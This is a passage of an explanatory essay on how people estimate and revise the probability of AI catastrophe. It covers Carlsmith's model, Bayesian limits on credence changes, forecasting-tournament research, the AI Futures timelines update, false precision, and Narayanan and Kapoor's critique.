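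Grace also considered several doubts that barely changed her estimate. She suspected that the people who had collected the arguments for AI risk were more eager to explain the danger than to check whether it was real. But she thought her own bias was probably in the opposite direction, because she would rather conclude that everything was fine.

### Good and bad reasons for a revision

Grace changed her estimate because her model omitted something, and Carlsmith changed his because his model implied something he didn't believe. New evidence is a more familiar reason. If researchers find a reliable way to detect dangerous goals in AI systems, everyone's estimate should probably fall, and a modeller can show which stage of the model has changed.

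Sometimes an estimate changes only because the question has changed. Grace began her talk by separating the risk that AI kills everyone from the risk that it takes control of the long-term future, and said she was mostly interested in control, so her 19% is not comparable with the 3% that FRI's experts gave to extinction from AI. Similarly, Carlsmith's 2021 figure rises from 5.1% to 7.9%, with no change in his views, if the question becomes how likely a catastrophe is *given* that the systems become feasible by 2070. A newspaper could wrongly report the difference as growing alarm.

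Critics can offer an argument the modeller hadn't considered, or simply show that a well-informed person disagrees. An argument usually points to something specific, as when Carlsmith and Soares discussed how closely two stages of Carlsmith's model were linked. It is less clear how to respond to disagreement alone. Carlsmith said in March 2022 that the disagreement among his reviewers disturbed him, since some put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 70% or 80% and others put it very low. He had taken this into account only hazily.

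He had treated two general doubts in a similar way in the original report. He thought that such specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts when he chose his stage numbers, but didn't say how much they changed the numbers. A reader who shares the doubts may reduce his total without knowing that it already allows for them. He could have prevented this by giving the stage numbers without any allowance and then making one separate adjustment for the doubts.

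Often, though, a modeller changes the answer because it feels wrong and they can't say why. Imagine someone who thought the risk was 20% before building a model, and whose model gives 5%. If they treat both numbers as evidence, they might settle on something in between:

final estimate = w × model's answer + (1 − w) × direct judgement

Here w is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the person gives to the model. At a weight of one half, the final estimate is 12.5%. At a weight of zero, the model has no effect, and the estimate would be 20% even if the model had given 1% or 50%. The person can check whether the model would affect their estimate by asking, before doing the multiplication, what they would report if the answer came out very high or very low.

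People can have good reason to adjust a model's estimate, because a direct judgement of the total can include knowledge that the model's stages leave out. Someone with experience may also recognise that the total is wrong before finding the error. The model can help correct a direct judgement too, but the two aren't independent. The modeller used much the same intuitions to choose the stage numbers, so averaging the two estimates can count the same intuition twice. A total the modeller had in mind beforehand can also pull the estimate towards it.

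Correcting real mistakes can make an estimate worse if the modeller looks for mistakes in only one direction. For example, a six-stage model might have three numbers that are too high by a factor of 1.2 and three that are too low by the same factor. The errors cancel, and the final estimate of 5% is exactly right. But the modeller expected a higher answer, so they look for numbers that are too low, find all three and fix them. Each change makes its own stage more accurate, but the final estimate is now 8.6%, which is too high by a factor of 1.7.

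A person who expected a lower answer would have found the other three. To guard against this, a modeller can look as hard for reasons to lower the estimate as for reasons to raise it. They can also commit to a rule in advance, as Kaufman did when he chose the probability at which he would sign up for cryonics.

### Gut feelings about a distant event

Carlsmith based his revision on a prediction about his own feelings, and he has written a lot about why he thinks that was reasonable.

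When he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later came to find the arguments strong, but they never felt real to him. He could picture burning cities in a nuclear war and people coughing blood in a pandemic, but he had no such image for AI. He once asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, how to imagine an AI killing everybody, and they answered "whirling knives."

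For years Joe Carlsmith took his lack of gut feeling about AI risk seriously as evidence. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, he explained that intellectual discussion can be more about belonging to a group than about the world, whereas gut feelings presumably evolved to notice real tigers and boulders. If he didn't feel that AI risk was real, perhaps that was because he and his friends were only playing with ideas.

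Carlsmith changed his mind when events he had predicted still surprised him. He and a colleague had built a simple model of AI progress that included a "wake-up," when the world would suddenly start to take AI seriously. After the release of ChatGPT, he thought something like it was happening. In April 2023, researchers put 25 AI characters into a small simulated town, where the characters did things like organise a Valentine's Day party. He suddenly felt that he was more likely to be living in a simulation himself, although a year earlier he would have said that such an experiment was very likely to happen. His gut feeling had not reflected information he already had.

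These examples show that a feeling of unreality is weak evidence against a prediction, but not that fear is good evidence for one. Carlsmith raised this objection himself. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate in advance, because their fear isn't evidence about the plane's safety. Fear of a very capable machine might be no more informative.

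He called this a judgement call and gave two reasons for usually trusting the later, closer view. His future self will have seen much more of what happened. Closeness can also help people understand what a word means, as a soldier may understand the word "casualty" better than a journalist with more accurate figures. He applied the rule in both directions, and said that if his future self met such a machine and wasn't very frightened, his present self should take that seriously too.

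The argument that Carlsmith's future self will have more information is the better of the two, but it only partly supports his revision. A person who is about to fly can check their fear against accident statistics, but there are none for AI catastrophes. In 2022 Carlsmith also hadn't encountered the machine or learned what his future self will know about it. He was imagining the encounter, and imagining it may have made a catastrophe seem more likely.

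Still, he had good reason to reconsider, because his earlier number didn't match what he expected to believe. The feeling is most useful if it makes the person ask what would justify it. For example, someone who expects to be frightened because nobody will know how to check the machine's goals has a reason to revise a particular stage of the model, but expecting to be frightened by the machine's cold voice gives no such reason.

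People's gut reactions can also be too weak when they see an event up close. Carlsmith noticed that an AI achievement often stops seeming important once it has happened, because it happens in the ordinary world, where the rest of his daily life is unchanged.

### How far a rational credence can move

Probability theory limits how people should expect their own credences to change. The limits apply to an ideal Bayesian, who has a full set of consistent credences. When an ideal Bayesian learns something, they switch to the probabilities they had already assigned on the assumption that it was true.

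Such a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Carlsmith's example, from 2023, was GPT-6, which was then a distant prospect. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart." They give an AI catastrophe a 50% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Their credence now should be:

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

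Suppose someone's estimate is 42%, with an 80% chance of rising 8 points to 50% and a 20% chance of falling 32 points to 10%. The expected change is zero, so this person can rationally predict that they will probably become more worried, yet have no reason to raise their estimate today.

Carlsmith had a different mistake in mind. Before GPT-6 exists it may not feel very threatening, so a person might put the chance of catastrophe at only 20% if the model is scary smart and 10% otherwise. If they think it has an 80% chance of being scary smart, their overall estimate is 18%. Then the model arrives, it is as smart as they expected, and they raise their estimate to 50%. A friend could exploit this by getting them to agree beforehand that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, they will sell the friend a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe. They accept because they expect the ticket to be worth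 $20 by then. Once the model arrives, they think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

In many situations, people should expect to move towards whatever they already think is true. A person who is 90% sure that a candidate will win an election should usually expect good news about the candidate. By the same logic, someone who thinks AI is probably safe should usually expect to find it more reassuring as time passes. But a suggestion of Grace's shows that there are exceptions:

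A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign saying so after one mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. She will most likely see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%, even though she will most likely survive.

Carlsmith's 2021 model has the same structure. It gave a 65% chance that the systems would become feasible, which should raise his estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%, and a 35% chance that they wouldn't, which should lower it to about zero. He should therefore have thought a modest rise more likely than a fall. But this doesn't explain why his estimate rose to more than 10% by the spring of 2022, when the systems he had described didn't yet exist. He must have met unexpected evidence or made a mistake in 2021. Carlsmith thought either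 was possible, and was happy to say that he had simply been wrong.

There is also a limit on how likely a large increase should be. If a person's credence is now p, the chance that it will ever reach x times p should be at most 1/x. Otherwise, the high values would pull the average of their future credences above p. A credence of 5% should have at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. Before Carlsmith's estimate doubled, he should therefore have given that at most a 50% chance of happening. A doubling isn't very surprising, and a single one is poor evidence that somebody reasons badly.

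The same limit is much stricter for people who give very low probabilities. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, and later said that was too high. Someone with that estimate should think there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. Others say that they are below 1 in 1,000 and will stay there until the argument for AI risk appears in a leading scientific journal. If such a paper would take them to 2%, they should think it has less than a 5% chance of appearing. By the same reasoning, someone who is 99.99% certain of disaster should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

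An ideal Bayesian's estimates would rarely rise by a large factor, but nobody is an ideal Bayesian, and Carlsmith warns against applying this limit too cleverly. In a dialogue he invented, one person demands the probability that the next US president will be a potato. The other reluctantly says 1 in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to 1 in 10⁴⁰. The first points out that such a large increase should have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. But the second person never had a considered credence in potato presidents and was making up numbers because the first insisted on one.

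When people change an estimate while building a model, the change often comes more from working out what their existing beliefs imply than from new evidence. Carlsmith learned nothing new about AI by dividing 5.1% by 65%, but he did learn the result, which an ideal Bayesian would already have known. It would be a mistake for someone in his position to keep the new estimate low only because the old one implied that a large increase was unlikely, since if the old estimate was bad, so was that implication.

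### How forecasters revise in practice

The limits on a single increase also restrict how often a credence should go up and down. One online commenter considered a person whose credence moves from 20% to 30% and back. Each rise should have at most a two-thirds chance of happening, and each fall at most a seven-eighths chance. The chance of ten rises and ten falls is therefore less than 0.5%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a related test of rational updating that doesn't require knowing what the right beliefs were. They measure a person's uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the person's credence. This is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence. For a Bayesian, the average movement must equal the average reduction in uncertainty, so someone who keeps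 changing their mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

For example, a person watches two coin tosses to see whether both land heads. Their credence starts at 1/4, so their uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, their credence drops to zero and stays there, which is a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, their credence rises to 1/2 and then goes to either 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals their initial uncertainty.

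Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters changed their estimates 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. People who changed their estimates a lot on one question tended to do the same on others, so this seems to be partly a personal habit. Prices in a large sports-betting market passed the test almost perfectly once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

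The test can't show which of a forecaster's revisions were mistakes, and it is weak for a single small probability. Under its crudest version, a person who starts at 5% and swings back and forth between 5% and 15% would have to make 95 swings before the pattern became suspicious. The commenter's method is stricter here, if the two levels are fixed in advance. Under that method, a Bayesian has less than a 3% chance of going from 5% to 15% and back three times.

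People can revise their estimates too much on average and still revise them too little when the evidence is strong. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most AI news is probably weak evidence about catastrophe. A person who follows it closely might therefore shift their estimate too far after each impressive demonstration, and not far enough after a discovery that should change their mind.

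In 2020 Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied which revision habits went with accuracy in a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. The most accurate forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended to make rare, large changes or repeat their first answer. Making small changes won't necessarily make someone accurate, because the people who made them also had better first estimates and so had less to correct, and those who revised often also looked up more information. Someone who discovers a large mistake should still correct it at once.

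It is also unclear what counts as a small change when the risk is low. Carlsmith's increase from 5% to 10% is five percentage points, but it doubles the estimated risk. The geopolitical forecasters also found out within months whether they had been right, and could learn from it.

FRI's 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument could change people's estimates of extinction risk. Experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then spent months debating them in teams, and could earn money by persuading others. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. At the end, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts.

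A superforecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% had little reason to expect to end up at 3%, because an eightfold increase should have had at most a 13% chance of happening. The experts' lack of movement is harder to explain this way. Someone at 3% already thinks extinction probably won't happen, and nothing in probability theory makes a fall to 0.38% surprising. Perhaps both groups had heard the main arguments before the tournament started, or perhaps the arguments depended on events that debate couldn't make happen sooner. The result suggests that publishing a model and inviting criticism won't, by itself, bring people's estimates together.

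### The AI Futures forecast of April 2026

New data and a new judgement both changed a recent forecast of when AI will reach a certain ability. The forecast isn't an estimate of risk, but earlier dates would affect stages such as the first stage of Carlsmith's model.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes a model of AI progress. Among other things, it estimates when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group calls AI that reaches this point an Automated Coder. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030.

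Their model relies heavily on "time horizons" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters switched to a newer version of METR's measurements and added several new AI models. They had previously thought the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo reduced this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. If a forecast needed ten more doublings at a steady rate, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 would bring the forecast date forward by 15 months.

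Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would have to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate, but he reduced the task length to one year because an AI model called Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A requirement one third as long would be met about 1.6 doublings sooner, or a little over six months at his new rate. The group's model is more complicated than a steady doubling, but the calculation shows that the lower requirement could account for a good part of the change.

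Kokotajlo may have counted the same AI model twice, once as a point on METR's trend and again as a reason to lower the requirement. He did if he was impressed only that Opus 4.6 could complete long tasks, because the trend already included this. But if the model was more useful to programmers than its time horizon had led him to expect, he had learned something new about how long a horizon is needed, and he was right to lower the requirement. The update doesn't give enough detail to settle this, but it lists the change separately, so a reader who disagrees can restore the three years.

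The forecasters also keep their overall views separate from the model's output. One author at the AI Futures Project thought that the biggest difference between his view and Kokotajlo's, outside the model, was a matter of "vibes." Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding would lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, and his colleague felt that it would take longer. They disclose this use of intuition, and readers can see the model's result without it.

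People can also change a forecast without new data, by thinking harder about it. In an online discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter said their views lay between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at their numbers more closely, they decided this wasn't quite right and moved to slightly later dates. They remarked that their views evidently weren't very stable.

Someone asked the AI Futures Project's forecasters whether another year of data should make them less uncertain. A reply on the project's blog said that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up," which is much the same principle as Augenblick and Rabin's. But it said the uncertainty could easily grow in a particular year. If progress was slower than expected, the likely dates would spread over more of the distant future. If the dates stayed the same or came closer, the forecasters would probably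 become a little more confident. In its second update of 2026, the project reported slightly earlier dates and said it felt somewhat more confident in them.

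## Why explicit models are distrusted as too precise

In 2026 a writer on an online forum put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 17.42%. The writer had multiplied the probabilities of a list of claims and got 42.22%. Experienced forecasters had given a much lower figure of 0.88% for a similar question, and the writer wanted to take them seriously, so the final estimate gave them a weight of 60%:

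0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The arithmetic is right, but the writer admitted that the 60% weight was largely arbitrary. A year earlier, the same writer had given the forecasters a weight of 80%, which would have made the answer 9.1%. Equal weights would have made it 21.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common way to combine probabilities, would have given about 4.9% with the same 60% weight. When the answer depends this much on an arbitrary choice, readers can learn nothing about the risk from the digits after the decimal point.

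Extra digits are still useful during a calculation. They let other people repeat the arithmetic and see which input matters, and they stop rounding errors from building up. If Carlsmith had rounded to a whole percentage after each of his six stages, he would have ended with 6% instead of 5.1%. But using an intermediate result as the headline figure can mislead readers into thinking the writer can tell 17.42% from 17.43%.

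People who dislike an estimate such as 17.42% may have any of four complaints. They may think that its digits imply data that don't exist, or that readers will trust it too much. They may doubt that a government could use it to justify a costly policy to the people who would pay. Or they may think that the model behind it leaves something out. Rounding to 17% removes the misleading digits and may slightly reduce the excess trust. But it doesn't add what the model left out, and it won't make the estimate more convincing to a company whose product the government has banned.

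### What rounding loses and what precision suggests

The data behind estimates of existential risk are often thin. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources and found that 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Even with a model and some data, estimates can differ widely. Two groups of scientists used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The number of digits each group should have reported matters little compared with that disagreement.

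Rounding too much is also a problem. In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events into broad categories, like the verbal ones that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals.

A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, helps show how much rounding can matter. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If events of some kind happen with probability p and a forecaster always says q, the average score is:

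(q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The first part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and the forecaster has no control over the second. If the right figure is 17.42%, saying 17% adds less than 0.00002, while saying 50% adds about 0.11. Rounding 2% down to zero adds only 0.0004, but it erases a chance of disaster that a government might treat very differently from no chance at all.

Friedman's result comes from questions with known answers, mostly about events a few months away. It is good evidence against replacing numbers with a few vague words for questions of that kind, but it can't show that anyone can tell a 17% chance of AI catastrophe from a 20% one.

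People also take a more precise estimate as a sign that the speaker is more confident, as Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues found in experiments in 2014. In everyday life this is a sensible guess, since someone who says the train leaves at 4:07 rather than "around four" has probably looked at a timetable. But the guess fails when the digits come from multiplying rough numbers together.

Beard and colleagues suspect that researchers have learned to take advantage of this. They think researchers leave out uncertainty mainly to protect their reputations, because admitting doubt makes a researcher seem less credible and explaining the reasoning gives critics something to attack. This is their judgement from reading the literature, not an experimental result.

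Some people who publish numerical estimates warn readers not to treat them as precise. The AI safety researcher who put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% said his numbers were best guesses meant to communicate what he believed, and that he wasn't claiming to have a calibrated model behind them. He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything. He told readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures", and said only one of them was even related to his day job.

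This answers the complaint about missing data, because he never claimed to have any. But readers still used the numbers more precisely than he had intended. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that time. One reader divided the first by the second to get 43%, multiplied that by a guess of 70%, and used the resulting 30% to argue that somebody else's estimate was too high. If the researcher had said 13% and 60% that day, which is within the range his answers vary with his mood, the same calculation would have given 15%.

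### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should ignore probability estimates of AI catastrophe. They accept that people can give probabilities to one-off events, and they don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity or as a help to private companies.

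Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a state that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, especially when the burden falls mainly on some of them, as it would if the state stopped companies from releasing AI models openly. If the restriction depends on a probability, the forecaster has to be able to explain that probability. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do this, and argue that all of them fail for AI.

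Forecasters can estimate some risks from past cases, as car insurers do. But Narayanan and Kapoor think none of the comparisons suggested for superintelligent AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, helps predict whether people will build it or lose control of it.

A forecaster can instead reason from a trusted theory, as scientists do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and work out from these how often large ones should happen. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI risk, which depends on inventions and political decisions.

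That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to FRI's 2022 tournament, where the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants' written reasons didn't reassure them either, because hardly anyone had used a quantitative model. Some speculated, for example, that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

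People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a number if their past forecasts have turned out well. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works for AI extinction, partly because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to something so different. They also argue that you can't tell from ordinary scores whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only one in a hundred is below 1%, and by the formula above, the second forecaster's average Brier score is worse by only about 0.0000003. Luck also affects every score, so Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show that she was worse.

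Their conclusion that this kind of exaggeration is impossible to detect is too strong. Their calculation gives the two forecasters different events and mixes the rare events with all the others, but a researcher could look only at the rare ones. Suppose the second forecaster says 1% for a thousand unrelated events that each have a true chance of one in a million. If 1% were right, about ten of them should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.004%, so seeing none would be strong evidence that she exaggerates. That would still be a poor guide to her judgement about AI extinction, so the argument has to rely on how different AI is from anything forecasters have practised on.

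Narayanan and Kapoor also expect estimates to be too high, partly because of who chooses to work on AI and partly because a high estimate can signal commitment. Scoring rules may push estimates up further. One popular rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of the range she considers plausible.

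This last point is weaker than the others, because a number near the top may be correct. As with the earlier range of 0.5%, 5% and 50%, the average of several possible risks can be well above the middle one, and the scoring rule rewards her for giving the average. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest her true belief might be closer to the middle value. But anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the average, because it accounts for the chance that the danger is much greater.

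### Replies to the argument

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, argued in a published reply that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the risk could be negligible and that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Readers can't tell how small "negligible" is or how large the increase would be.

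The reply also gave an example of a forecast that was useful even though no set of past cases clearly applied. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Over the following weeks, some news outlets said that an invasion was unlikely or wouldn't happen. Metaculus's combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

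This is one successful forecast, and its author chose it after it had succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, where forecasters can see armies massing at borders and learn the outcome within weeks. The example therefore doesn't show that forecasting works for human extinction caused by AI.

The reply is better on how numbers help people compare their expectations. In its example, one person puts the risk from AI at 1 in a million and another puts it at 10%. They consider an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives this a 1% chance and says it would raise their risk estimate to 1 in 1,000. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%, because they more or less expected it.

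The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of ending up at 1 in 1,000 alone makes the present risk at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the person's stated estimate. The error seems to have gone unnoticed in the reply. But it supports the case for numbers, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "negligible" and "more worried".

The reply also suggests checking who has been right about AI over short periods, and trusting those people more. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, but warn that the questions may be too narrow to matter. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, on a question that defined "intelligence" by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast because of that definition, but they didn't think it was much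 evidence of whether AI would replace workers, let alone kill everyone.

None of this fully answers their claim about justification. A forecast can be clear, consistent and useful for discussion, and a company may still fairly ask why it should lose money because of it. The difficulty is that a government can't avoid the question by throwing the numbers away. Suppose a safety rule would cost $2 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.4%:

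0.5 × 0.4% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

A government that rejects a rule meant to prevent a disaster because it costs too much is acting as though the disaster is too unlikely to justify the expense, and people who fear the disaster can demand a justification for that judgment too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the warnings that engineers gave before the Challenger accident, argues that imprecise and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management. Like people estimating AI risk, the engineers had no large trials to rely on. Decision-makers have to use the rough evidence available, because doing nothing is also a choice.

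The example also shows that the government may not need a precise estimate of the risk, as long as it knows whether the risk is above or below 0.4%. It also needs to know whether the rule would halve the risk, which may be just as hard to establish.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented that such policies should also help if the risk is high. That seems right, and it would rule out some policies that appeal only to people who have already decided that the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a note, where they explain that they examine only the reasons why estimates might be too high because, in their view, people are using high estimates to justify restrictions, so those people must defend their numbers first. That is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof,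 but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A model always leaves out the chance that it is itself mistaken. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how this affects very small estimates.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The catastrophe can happen with A true or with A false, and these possibilities don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

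P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Applying the rule for conditional probability to each part gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only the risk on the assumption that its reasoning is right. Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, to the risk of about 1 in a billion from the case where the report is sound. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both of the reader's numbers in their example, which raises the total to about 1 in a million.

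The chance of a serious flaw in a risk model may be 1 in 1,000 or higher. One estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the calculations. Experts can also calculate correctly using a model that omits something important. In 1954, fallout from an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo killed a Japanese fisherman. The bomb's designers had expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

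Sometimes the underlying theory is wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he couldn't have allowed for radioactivity, which nobody had discovered. To keep these kinds of failure apart, Ord and colleagues split the chance that an argument is sound into three parts:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

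Their main application was to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis, for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States, used about 30 steps to put the risk from an exotic form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had run for five years when two other researchers found a gap in its safety case. The analysis had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, the researchers still put the risk at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

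*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano later spoke at a conference of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, although physicists had published no figure. In the formula, a number that small is effectively zero, so the total depends on how likely the safety argument is to be wrong and how dangerous the collider would be if it is.

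The weak point in this method is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, because Ord and colleagues say very little about how to estimate it. They think it would be bold to put it below 0.15% for the Large Hadron Collider without a further argument. But most mistakes in a safety report don't make the thing it describes dangerous. A report with a misplaced decimal point is flawed, but the collider may be just as safe. If a reader thinks the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in a million, the overall estimate rises only from 1 in a billion to about 2 in a billion. The formula is correct whatever the numbers, but two people who disagree about this probability can still reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

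Independent arguments reduce the problem. If two unrelated safety arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. The main study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence. The first was that such black holes would evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they couldn't lose their electric charge either, and we would already have seen their effects in nature. The third was that if this was wrong too, the survival of certain dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. The arguments share some physics, so they aren't fully independent, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

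Model error affects most estimates of AI risk differently from estimates of very small risks. When a risk is estimated at 1 in a billion, almost any other number is higher, so doubt about the estimate pushes it up. When the estimate is 5%, as in Carlsmith's original model, doubt can push it either way. Suppose someone gives that model an even chance of being sound. If they would put the risk at 1% without the model, their overall estimate is about 3%, and if they would put it at 20%, their overall estimate is about 12.5%. For the same reason, someone whose model puts the chance of disaster at 99.9% should usually lower that number to allow for mistakes.

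A 2023 online version of Carlsmith's model dealt with this by letting users choose how much weight to give his six stages and how much to give broader considerations. Some of these considerations lowered the estimate, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom, while others raised it, such as the comparison between advanced AI and a new species more capable than humans. A group of researchers who discussed the model suggested a ratio of 1:1, which gave the broader considerations more weight than the default setting did. They noted that financial markets weren't behaving as if hugely powerful AI was close, and that the arguments for AI risk hadn't received much thorough outside criticism.

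If the user takes a simple average, using a 1:1 ratio is the same as giving the model an even chance of being sound. The ratio has the same weakness as the 60% in the 17.42% estimate, because no data show that it should be 1:1 rather than 3:1. But stating the weight lets other people change it. The researchers also thought Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question made his answer too optimistic, so they had reasons to move it in both directions.

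Narayanan and Kapoor draw a harsher conclusion from the same problem. They point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. A forecaster who allows for both must therefore finish with a guess, however carefully they built the model. This is a good reason to publish the model's result and the final estimate separately, so that nobody mistakes the guess for a calculation.

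### One chain of guesses or several perspectives

Averaging a model with other views still treats every guess as an ordinary number. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, argued that people make better decisions if they limit the influence of uncertain arguments. A sequence thinker breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and gives more weight to the conclusions of those that seem solid.

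His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then allows for doubt. She cuts the vaccine charity's figure by 50% twice, leaving a quarter of it. She cuts the space charity's figure by 95%, 75%, 80% and another 95%, leaving 1/8,000. Even after these cuts, the space charity wins if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which is easy to reach when the calculation includes everyone who might ever live on other planets.

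Given the same facts, the cluster thinker counts the calculation in favour of the space charity, but she doesn't trust it much and won't let the size of its result outweigh everything else. She chooses the vaccine charity because it seems better run, experts prefer it, and charities like it have a better record.

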